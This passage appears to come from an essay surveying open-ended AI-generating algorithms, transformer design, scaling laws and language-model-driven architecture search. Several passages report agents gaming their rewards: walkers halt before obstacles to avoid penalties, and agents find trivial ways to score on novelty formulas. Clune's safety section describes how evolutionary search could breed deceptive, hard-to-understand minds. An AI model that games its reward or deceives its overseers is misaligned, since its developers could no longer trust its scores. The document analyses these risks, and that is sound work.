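Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), with Clune as one of the senior researchers, tried this on a small scale in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. Their agents are simulated two-legged walkers on two-dimensional obstacle courses, each controlled by a neural network with about 2,800 weights. A walker gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

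POET starts with a flat course and an untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

1. **Create courses.** Once a walker scores at least 200, POET can make altered copies of its course, for example with wider gaps or higher stumps. It admits a copy only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are hopeless or trivial. Among the rest, it prefers those that differ most from earlier courses. When there are more than 20 active courses, it retires the oldest.
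2. **Train walkers.** Each walker practises on its own course.
3. **Move walkers.** At regular intervals, POET tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor replaces the resident.

The training method, called evolution strategies, tries 512 random variations of a walker's weights and moves the weights towards the variations that scored well:

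$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\epsilon_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ random changes, $\sigma$ for the size of the changes, $E$ for the score and $\alpha$ for the learning rate. Suppose there is a single weight, equal to 1, with $\sigma=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$. If a weight of 1.1 scores 12 and a weight of 0.9 scores 10, the update is 0.01 ÷ (2 × 0.1) × (12 − 10) = 0.1, so the new weight is 1.1.

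One walker shows why moving between courses helps. It had learned to shuffle along flat ground without standing up. POET put a copy on a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET later moved the standing walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The original crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

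### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers on them from scratch, using the same training method. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, far below the 230 needed to count as solving a course. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

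The researchers also tried a conventional curriculum that began with flat ground and gradually approached the target course. This often worked at the lowest of three difficulty levels but failed at the two higher ones. When they ran POET without moving walkers between courses, it solved no courses at the highest level.

These comparisons favour POET in two ways. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, and nobody can direct POET to solve a course chosen in advance. Each curriculum run also got only as much training as POET had used on the direct line of courses leading to the target, whereas the full POET run explored many other lines and took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Even so, the results show that a learning method that fails on a hard task can succeed if it is trained on the right tasks first, and that people may not be able to guess which tasks those are.

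### When the obstacle courses run out

The first version of POET described each course with a few numbers, such as the width of the gaps, so it could produce only a limited range of obstacles. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) used a small evolving network to generate the terrain instead. They also measured novelty in a more general way, by checking whether a course changes the ranking of the walkers. A walker that keeps one leg raised may come last on flat ground, where this wastes energy, but first on a course full of stumps.

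Wang and colleagues counted how many new courses each version invented and solved. The original POET stalled after about 20,000 rounds. The enhanced version was still making progress at 60,000, after about 12 days on 750 cores. But they expect that it too would eventually run out of new obstacle courses, unlike life on Earth, which has not run out of challenges.

Clune's long-term answer is a "Darwin Complete" system, his term for one that can generate any possible learning environment. A neural network could in theory do this, creating whole virtual worlds with sound, touch and smell. Clune admits that there may be too many possible worlds to search. He suggests that researchers might have to limit the search to worlds that obey the laws of physics, but any such limit could exclude the worlds that matter.

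### XLand: millions of tasks from a few parts

DeepMind built a much larger set of tasks called XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). Each task combines a three-dimensional world, a game and the other players. The worlds contain movable objects in four shapes and three colours. Goals combine simple relations such as being near, holding or seeing something. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to stay out of sight. During training, a program kept selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents.

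According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, or roughly 850 years of play at the game's normal speed. The agents then earned at least some reward in every computer-generated test task that a human could solve, though this is a low bar because a single moment in the right position was enough. More impressively, they could play capture the flag without having trained on it. They often moved objects around by trial and error until they recognised that they had reached the goal. With about 30 minutes of further training, they could also learn some complex tasks that agents starting from scratch failed to learn.

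DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Objects now followed rules, some of them hidden. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might disappear when they came near each other, and a purple cube appear. These rules allowed more than $10^{40}$ different tasks. An agent called AdA got several attempts at each task and could remember earlier ones, so it learned to experiment first and then use what it had found. On new tasks written by people, it improved about as quickly as human players, without any change to its weights.

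AdA links two of Clune's pillars, because training on a wide range of generated tasks produced a new way of learning inside the network. But this still depended on the network's design, which people had chosen. Agents with a transformer could adapt in this way, while those with an ordinary recurrent network could not.

### Who decides what is interesting?

All of XLand's $10^{40}$ tasks involve moving, finding or combining a few kinds of object. An agent could master every one of them without learning to speak or count money. Evolution took place in a rich natural world, with physics, chemistry, weather and other living things. Engineers have to build a world for their agents, and simulating a detailed one could take far more computation than simulating the brains in it. If they simplify the world, they also decide which abilities will be useful there, so they still design part of the mind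 indirectly.

A richer world offers endless possible tasks, so the search also needs a way of selecting those worth learning. Clune called this a wide open question in 2019. His best suggestion was to reward environments in which agents with earlier experience learn faster than beginners but still have something to learn.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, including Clune, 2023) explains why learning progress alone is not enough for choosing an agent's tasks. An agent could keep improving forever by learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Researchers have tried to write formulas for novelty or interest, but agents tend to find trivial ways to score well on them. The paper instead proposes asking a language model which tasks are interesting. People write constantly about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing should have picked up some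 of that judgement.

They tested this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 useful tasks with 90 boring variations, such as collecting a slightly different amount of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult tasks. GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting, and the system made the boring ones a thousand times less likely to come up. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained on tasks chosen at random or by learning progress alone. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks counted as interesting. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise obvious repetition, which is much easier than recognising a step towards general intelligence.

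Language models can also create the tasks. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) points out that they can both vary existing examples and judge them, and so fill the roles of mutation and selection. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes code for new environments and their rewards. In principle, this could produce any task that a computer can simulate.

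### Generated tasks and worlds in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, again including Clune, applied these ideas to three-dimensional video games in *SIMA 2* (2025). The agent is based on Google's Gemini model. One Gemini model generates its tasks, and another scores each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts.

The team tried this in ASKA, a survival game that SIMA 2 had not seen in training. The agent at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than experienced human players. Gemini provided both the training signal and these scores, so the agent may partly have learned what Gemini rewards. But in a separate test, where people gave the agent instructions, it got much further through the game than it had before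 the practice, building a shelter within an hour.

SIMA 2 also practised in worlds generated by Genie 3, a neural network that produces each new scene in response to the agent's actions. After practising in city scenes, it improved at most test tasks in natural landscapes, such as finding a red mushroom. The team describes this as a preliminary first example of an agent learning inside the kind of universal world model that Clune proposed. The tasks were mainly about navigation, and SIMA 2 still has a short memory and struggles with long tasks.

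*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a language model to simulate seven kinds of environment for software agents. The simulator can generate situations designed to be difficult, and agents that practised on them did better than agents trained only in real environments. Generated worlds are also becoming a consumer product. Google opened Genie 4 to subscribers in November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The system turns text and images into photorealistic worlds that people can explore and change in real time, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*.

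Clune had already suggested in 2019 that an environment generator could draw on the internet, including its videos, textbooks and existing tests. This would make the tasks more relevant to our world and the resulting AI easier to communicate with. SIMA 2's judge, Gemini, had learned from an enormous amount of human-made material before the search began, whereas evolution had no judge that already knew what intelligent beings find interesting. Human data may well make open-ended search practical, but the success of a search that depends on it would not be evidence that search can replace human knowledge.

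### Clune's safety concerns

Clune thinks AI-GAs are more dangerous than the manual approach, because their purpose is to start a runaway process that produces something more intelligent than people. He expects to see signs of progress first, but thinks a sudden jump is possible. Researchers might combine the right ingredients with enough computation and realise only afterwards what they had made.

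They would also have less control over its values. If agents had to compete for survival, as animals do, the process could favour violence and deception. Researchers might create such incentives by accident, or accept them because they seemed to produce results faster. Since nobody would have assembled the resulting mind piece by piece, its makers would probably not understand how it worked. Clune notes that ordinary neural networks are already very hard to understand, so the difference in understanding may be small. But people might need years to understand a mind produced this way, and safety would depend on understanding it immediately.

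Clune published the proposal despite these risks. He thought someone would probably take this path if it was the fastest, and that society would be better prepared if it knew the dangers. He urged AI-GA researchers to do safety work themselves and to stay in constant contact with safety specialists. He has since co-founded the startup Recursive Superintelligence, according to Lila's *What's a science startup doing with an open-endedness team*.

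Clune's last concern is that sufficiently complex artificial agents might be able to suffer. Evolution caused immense animal suffering before it produced the human mind, and he asks whether it would be right to run a similar process if suffering helped it succeed, or whether society should ban such algorithms.

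## The scaled transformer: a general model without a cognitive design

The broadest AI systems of 2026 descend from the transformer, a network layout originally meant for translation. Researchers designed it by hand rather than finding it through an open-ended search. Companies now train much larger versions on trillions of words, and these are the main test of whether a flexible model and enough computation can substitute for designing a mind.

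### How a transformer works

Before 2017, most language networks were recurrent and slow to train, because a recurrent network cannot process the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which has no recurrence. Each word draws information directly from other words, so a computer can process all the words of a training text at once.

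The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original base model, and adds numbers that mark the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately.

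For attention, the layer multiplies every token's vector by three grids of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the other token's value it takes in. For all tokens at once, this is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of each key. The product $QK^T$ contains a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, as it does with the operations' scores in DARTS.

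Suppose a model is processing the last token of "The cat left the mat because it". To keep the sums short, this example uses only three of the tokens, and the query for "it" is set to (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 67% | (1, 0) |
| mat | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 24% | (0, 1) |
| it | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 9% | (0, 0) |

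The output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1), or (0.67, 0.24), so most of the information "it" receives comes from "cat". Training found the weights that produce these queries and keys, without anyone writing a rule about pronouns. The model divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because vectors with many components give large scores, which would put nearly all the attention on one token and make the gradients used in training nearly zero.

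Each layer of the original base model ran eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel with separate weights. The feed-forward network expanded each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero and reduced the result to 512 again. Each part adds its output to its input. After the last layer, another softmax gives a probability for every possible next token. A language model selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

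### What the layout leaves out

Those are nearly all the parts of a transformer. It has no planner, no store of goals, no module for grammar and no separate memory for facts or past events. The facts a trained model has learned are somewhere in its weights, in a form determined by training. The text in its context serves as short-term memory.

Vaswani and colleagues justified the layout on computational grounds, not with a theory of thought. In a recurrent network, information from the first of 1,000 words passes through 999 steps to reach the last, and such long paths make connections hard to learn. Attention connects the two words in one step. It also takes less computation for typical sentences. With $n$ tokens and vectors of length $d$, the work grows as $n^2d$ in an attention layer and as $nd^2$ in a recurrent layer, so for a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, attention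 needs about a tenth as much. At a million tokens, attention needs more computation than recurrence, which is why designers keep revising it.

The larger of the original models trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs, using about $2.3\times10^{19}$ FLOP. It beat the best earlier English-to-German system by two BLEU points with less than a third of that system's training computation. The FLOP figure doesn't include the computation spent on designs that failed. A note in the paper credits Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants", so the transformer also came out of an outer loop, which people ran by hand.

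### The bitter lesson

Drawing on seventy years of AI research, Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods eventually outperform those that rely on built-in human knowledge. Sutton attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so building in human knowledge looks like the best way to make progress. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

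Sutton's essay, reposted as *The bitter lesson of AI research*, also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents and build in only the methods that can discover such things. Designers of cognitive architectures mostly do the opposite, and Sutton would leave out most of the ingredients that Lake and colleagues take from infant psychology.

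In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that AI needs sophisticated algorithms, provided they scale with computation rather than with human input. People sometimes take the lesson to mean that design doesn't matter, but he rejects this reading. He also sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning, though he says researchers habitually neglect one for the sake of the other.

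The transformer fits Sutton's lesson well. Its design includes very little that is specific to language, and it lets thousands of chips work on the same text at once. But the lesson generalises from cases that Sutton picked in hindsight, and it gives no way to tell in advance which general method will scale.

### Predicting the loss from size and data

For language models, researchers turned the idea of scaling into a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion weights and fitted their final losses to

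$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model the formula gives

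$$L\approx1.69+0.083+0.163\approx1.94.$$

An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had four times as many weights, 280 billion, but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its terms in the formula are 1.69, 0.052 and 0.251, which add up to 1.99. The two training runs used roughly the same amount of computation, but the formula predicts that the smaller model, Chinchilla, should perform better. It did, answering 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

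A loss of 1.99 corresponds to giving the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 13.6%, and 1.94 to about 14.4%. This tiny improvement in prediction accompanied a large improvement in exam results. The formula predicts only the loss, and no comparable formula predicts which abilities a model with a given loss will have.

It also shows that returns diminish quickly. Halving the size penalty takes nearly 8 times as many weights, and halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as much data.

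Earlier scaling research by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra computation to enlarge the model. Ten times as much computation called for a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. They traced part of the difference to the learning rate, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered on the same schedule in every run. Losses measured partway through such a run make short training look worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues' result became a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per weight, whereas GPT-3 had trained on fewer than two.

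The constants are less certain than the rule. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size for Gopher's compute budget in three ways, and one of them, a fitted formula, gave about 40 billion weights, well below the other two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate that fit from partly reconstructed data, and disputes the published estimates and their narrow margins of error. The rule is also optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. Developers who expect millions of users now train smaller models on far more data than is optimal under the rule, because a smaller model needs less computation per use.

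### How much does the layout matter?

The formula has no term for architecture. Every model used to derive it was a transformer, so it cannot show whether another architecture would have done as well.

Researchers have proposed hundreds of changes to the transformer. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) compared more than forty of them on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation. The team rebuilt them all in the same software, using models with about 223 million weights. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. The useful ones were mainly small adjustments, changes that added weights or slowed the model down, or ideas first developed in the same software. The team asked the inventors of 12 changes to check the rebuilt versions, and all six who replied confirmed that the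 versions were correct.

A layout may also help at one size and hurt at another. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models in ten layouts, with 15 million to 40 billion weights. One layout was the Evolved Transformer, which an evolutionary search had found. Lower losses and higher scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, indicate better performance.

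| Size | Loss, plain | Loss, evolved | SuperGLUE, plain | SuperGLUE, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The evolved layout was slightly ahead on the tests at the two smallest sizes and behind at the rest. The pairs do not match exactly in size, since the largest evolved model had 2.2 billion weights and the plain one 2.9 billion, but the evolved one needed more computation to run. Across the ten layouts, the plain transformer improved fastest with scale, though some variants beat it at particular sizes. This is a problem for architecture search, which depends on small trials, because a search that stopped at the second row would have picked the layout that did worse on SuperGLUE at larger sizes.

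Five years after the first comparison, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer changes in models with 1.2 billion weights. After allowing for chance, two clearly improved average accuracy on twelve tests, by 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points. The second failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion weights. Squaring the output of a simple function, a change found by the Primer search, gained half a point, too little to rule out chance. Replacing softmax with another function raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut accuracy by 16 points, so serious damage may not show up in the loss alone.

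All these studies compare variants of the transformer or its close relatives. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of less than 10 by changing components, and less than 100 after adding estimates from other research.

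They propose that this is because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Their LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance of model size and data reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else together by only about 2.6. The combined reduction is roughly 3,400-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

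The largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude. It might also be smaller with a better-tuned LSTM. The direction still matches the other studies, which also found that most changes made little difference after one very important change of layout.

Training data may matter more than those later changes. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven datasets from the same years. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the computation, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the computation. The experimenters caution that small models benefit most from carefully filtered text. Much of the work on layouts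 was instead meant to keep the calculation from breaking down in enormous training runs.

### What designers still choose by hand

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full layouts of their strongest models, so the best evidence comes from companies that release their weights. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, 96 attention heads, vectors of 7,168 numbers and a limit of about a million tokens of text. Nearly every layer has 896 small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of a single feed-forward network. For each token, the model uses 16 chosen experts and two that are always on, so only 104 billion weights, under 4% of the total, are active at once.

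People choose these numbers and revise them from one version to the next. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running such models, compares K3 with its predecessor, K2.5. K2.5 had 61 layers, all with the same kind of attention, and 384 experts. In K3, 69 layers use linear attention and the other 24 use full attention. Three months later, Moonshot changed those 24 layers again in K3.1 Pro. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that a learned component now selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each token to attend to.

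Training sets the weights, and the weights determine which experts handle which tokens and which earlier positions matter, without anyone assigning one expert to grammar and another to arithmetic.

According to Raschka, almost every new component in K3 exists to save computation or memory. The exception, attention residuals, lets a layer draw on the outputs of many earlier layers instead of only the running total. Moonshot reported a small but consistent improvement from it. Zhao and colleagues had tested a version of the idea in their much smaller models, where it cut accuracy by six points. The results might differ because of model size, training settings or the exact version used. Narang and colleagues met much the same difficulty in 2021.

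Designers therefore still make many decisions, but very few of them are about cognition. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* describes models from 2019 and 2025 as strikingly similar in structure. K3 departs from that structure more than most models do, but like the 2017 transformer, it has no planner.

### Organisation that nobody designed

Training makes parts of these uniform layers specialise. Vaswani and colleagues noticed that different heads in their translation model had learned different jobs, and that many followed the grammar or meaning of a sentence. Such observations show only that a pattern exists. To test whether a model relies on it, researchers disable the part involved and measure what the model can no longer do. Han and colleagues' finding that damaging the neurons for one task mostly harmed related tasks is evidence of this kind.

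AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied a method from neuroscience to 18 language models. Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by looking for parts of the brain that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of meaningless words. The same comparison identified language-selective units in the models. Disabling these units caused severe problems with language tasks, while disabling randomly chosen units did not. Some models also had specialised units for reasoning or for understanding other people, but this varied widely, so training does not always produce the same arrangement.

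Other research has found circuits for abstract rules. Suppose a prompt gives several triples of unrelated words in which the third word repeats the first, and the model has to complete a new triple. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced how a model does this in three stages. Attention heads in early layers represent each word by its role in the pattern, in effect as "A" or "B". Heads in the middle layers work out which role comes next, and later heads retrieve the word that fills it. Disabling these heads made the model worse at the task.

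This resembles the use of variables in Soar's rules, except that no programmer supplied it. It weakens the argument that designers must build symbols into a general mind. But the circuit handles very simple rules, and finding it does not show that longer chains of reasoning work the same way.

### What these models can do

The evaluation group METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here is the time a skilled person would need for the task. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, the length doubles about every 3.6 months.

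Mathematics has changed even more visibly. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, using about 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question about waves open since 1991. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months.

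These results required more than next-token prediction. Developers train the models further with rewards for solving problems, let them reason at length before answering, and connect them to tools and to one another. But these additions contain no hand-written theory of mathematics, and the underlying network is still general.

The models are less impressive on ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI describes giving six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important findings.

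They also still fail on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that people find simple but that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on one try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly changed versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. Most of the errors were in visual perception. If general intelligence is defined as requiring an educated adult's breadth, these gaps count against the models, even though they exceed most adults in mathematics.

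Another gap is learning on the job. A new employee is usually much better after six months, because experience changes the employee's brain. A deployed language model normally keeps the same weights. It can adapt to the text it is currently processing, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show, and it can consult saved notes. Sutton does not accept these as substitutes for continued learning. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he finds it strange to claim expert-level ability for a system that has stopped learning. His objection is as much about what intelligence is as about what it can do, since a model can prove a theorem with fixed weights. Continued learning may matter more for work that depends on years of accumulated experience.

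### Human text as a hidden source of design

The transformer's layout is based on little knowledge of how minds work, but its training data comes from people, whose writing is shaped by evolved brains and thousands of years of culture. A model that predicts this writing well has to capture some of the structure behind it, such as how people explain causes, divide a task into steps or guess what others want. On this view, the text supplies much of the design that seems to be missing from the layout. The success of language models would then not be evidence that a flexible network and computation alone can produce a general mind.

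People also shape the data deliberately. The podcast's experiment represents 2019 with a dataset of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. For Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues drew 30% of the training text from books and only 4% from computer code, and repeated Wikipedia more than three times. The best recent datasets rely on programs that people have trained to recognise useful text. People continue to make choices after pretraining. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes an industry of companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

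One reply is that this makes no difference to an engineer, because the text exists and a method that needs it can still produce a general mind. Humans too, on this view, depend on what earlier generations wrote down. That is a good answer to whether scale can work in practice, but it doesn't defend the comparison with evolution, which had no text to learn from.

A stronger reply is that models have gone beyond their data. No model could have copied a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, because nobody had written one down. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games. But the new proofs use concepts and methods that mathematicians had built up over centuries, and AlphaZero had a perfect simulation of a game with a few fixed rules. These cases show that learning can go further than its human starting point, or do without one in a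 narrow domain, but not that it could reach general intelligence without one.

A direct test would be to train a large model only on data that no person had written, filmed or selected, and see how general it became. Until someone does this successfully, it will remain unclear how much of a language model's generality comes from the learner and how much from the people it learned from.

### Is another paradigm necessary?

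Sutton thinks the reliance on human data will eventually hold language models back. He considers them both a good and a bad example of the bitter lesson. They gained enormously from computation because the internet provided so much data to learn from, but the internet is finite. His big world hypothesis is that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to its current situation. His alternative is an agent, such as the proposed OaK, that never stops learning from its own experience.

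Many developers hope that synthetic data, which programs or models generate, will make up for the limited supply of human text. Sutton calls this a big mistake. His colleague Khurram Javed gives the example of a drone that has to navigate by echoes, like a bat. Someone who already understands echolocation would have to decide what data to generate, so human expertise limits what the method can achieve.

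Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, suggested that the training loss could determine which data is good, and pointed out that several new self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build the simulators and repair them whenever they failed to match reality. Huang and Javed disagree about who runs the outer loop. Javed is right about the bottleneck if only people can notice and correct the mismatches, but the bottleneck would ease if language models could do more of that work.

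The contrast between learning from human data and learning from experience is also less sharp than it was. Developers already let models attempt millions of problems and learn from the results, though mostly before release and on tasks that people chose. Dwarkesh Podcast attributes much of the progress of the last two years to this training.

The Tokyo company Sakana AI (2026), whose technical chief, Llion Jones, co-invented the transformer, makes a more cautious case for looking elsewhere. Sakana says that current models produce confident-sounding falsehoods, do badly in truly new situations and use a lot of energy, while brains learn continuously and from far less data. It argues that it would be surprising if no major breakthroughs were left. Sakana accepts that scaling might reach general intelligence anyway, but says it would still want systems as efficient as a brain.

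Efficiency is a good reason to look for other designs, but it isn't evidence of a limit to what transformers can do. The comparison with brains also omits whatever evolution put into the genome. Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar games counts against the broadest version of Sakana's criticism about new situations, though those games are short and have clear goals.

Sakana expects that a better paradigm may at first perform worse than the transformer, as neural networks did for decades before they overtook other methods. Gundlach and colleagues' results make this plausible, because an advantage that grows with scale can look small, or even negative, in a small experiment. Someone may already have tried the transformer's successor and abandoned it after a disappointing test, but it would be hard to tell such a design from one that doesn't work.

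## Language models that design architectures

Researchers also use large transformers to search for better networks. A language model writes the code for a new architecture, an outer loop trains and scores it, and the result is fed back to the model for the next attempt. This combines search with scale, and it could find designs that nobody thought to include in a search space.

### Code instead of a list of parts

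The architecture searches of 2016 to 2021 mostly combined operations from a list that people had written. A language model that writes ordinary code doesn't need such a list, so in principle it can propose any network that a computer can run.

AutoML-Zero also searched over programs, but its mutations were random, and nearly all random programs learn nothing. A language model is trained on research papers and a great deal of code, so it can propose changes based on earlier work. Its training partly replaces the search space as the limit on which designs are tried. No rule excludes an unfamiliar design, but the model is unlikely to generate one.

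Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies this method to algorithms in general. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and evolutionary selection determines which programs to develop further. In Andrej Karpathy's simpler autoresearch (2026), a single agent edits the training code of a small transformer, trains the model for a few minutes, and keeps the change if the model improves. ASI-ARCH, from a group in Shanghai, is a much larger attempt to discover new architectures.

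### How ASI-ARCH works

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used ASI-ARCH to improve linear attention, the faster substitute for full attention. The search started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention model that people had designed. Each experiment has five steps:

1. The system picks one of the ten best designs so far to modify, and four from places 11 to 50 as further examples.
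2. A language model reads summaries of these designs and relevant notes from about 100 human papers. It then writes the new code and explains the change.
3. Other models reject ideas that merely repeat earlier ones and look for errors, such as code that lets the network see the words it has to predict.
4. The system trains a version with 20 million weights on a billion tokens. A debugging agent repairs crashes, and a monitor stops any run that is more than twice as slow as the baseline or has a suspiciously low loss.
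5. A language model compares the result with those of closely related designs and records what it has learned for later rounds.

The score that guides selection is

$$\text{Fitness}=\frac{1}{3}\Big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}})+\sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}})+J\Big].$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark scores. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ gives 0.5 for no improvement and levels off towards 1 as the improvement grows. The last term, $J$, is a language model's score from 0 to 1 for the design's novelty, efficiency, complexity and elegance.

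The judge rates designs from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet fixed at 5, which converts to 0.44. A design that performs exactly like DeltaNet and gets the same rating has a fitness of (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.44) ÷ 3 = 0.48. A rating of 8 would raise this to 0.59, although the network works no better. The judge's rating also gains influence as the search goes on, because $\sigma$ levels off. After about 900 experiments, further measured gains added less and less to the fitness. Xu and colleagues intended the judge to have this influence, so that the search would favour principled and varied designs over ones that merely raise a benchmark score. But it makes a language model's judgement, which comes largely from human writing, an important part of the fitness score.

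### What 1,773 experiments found

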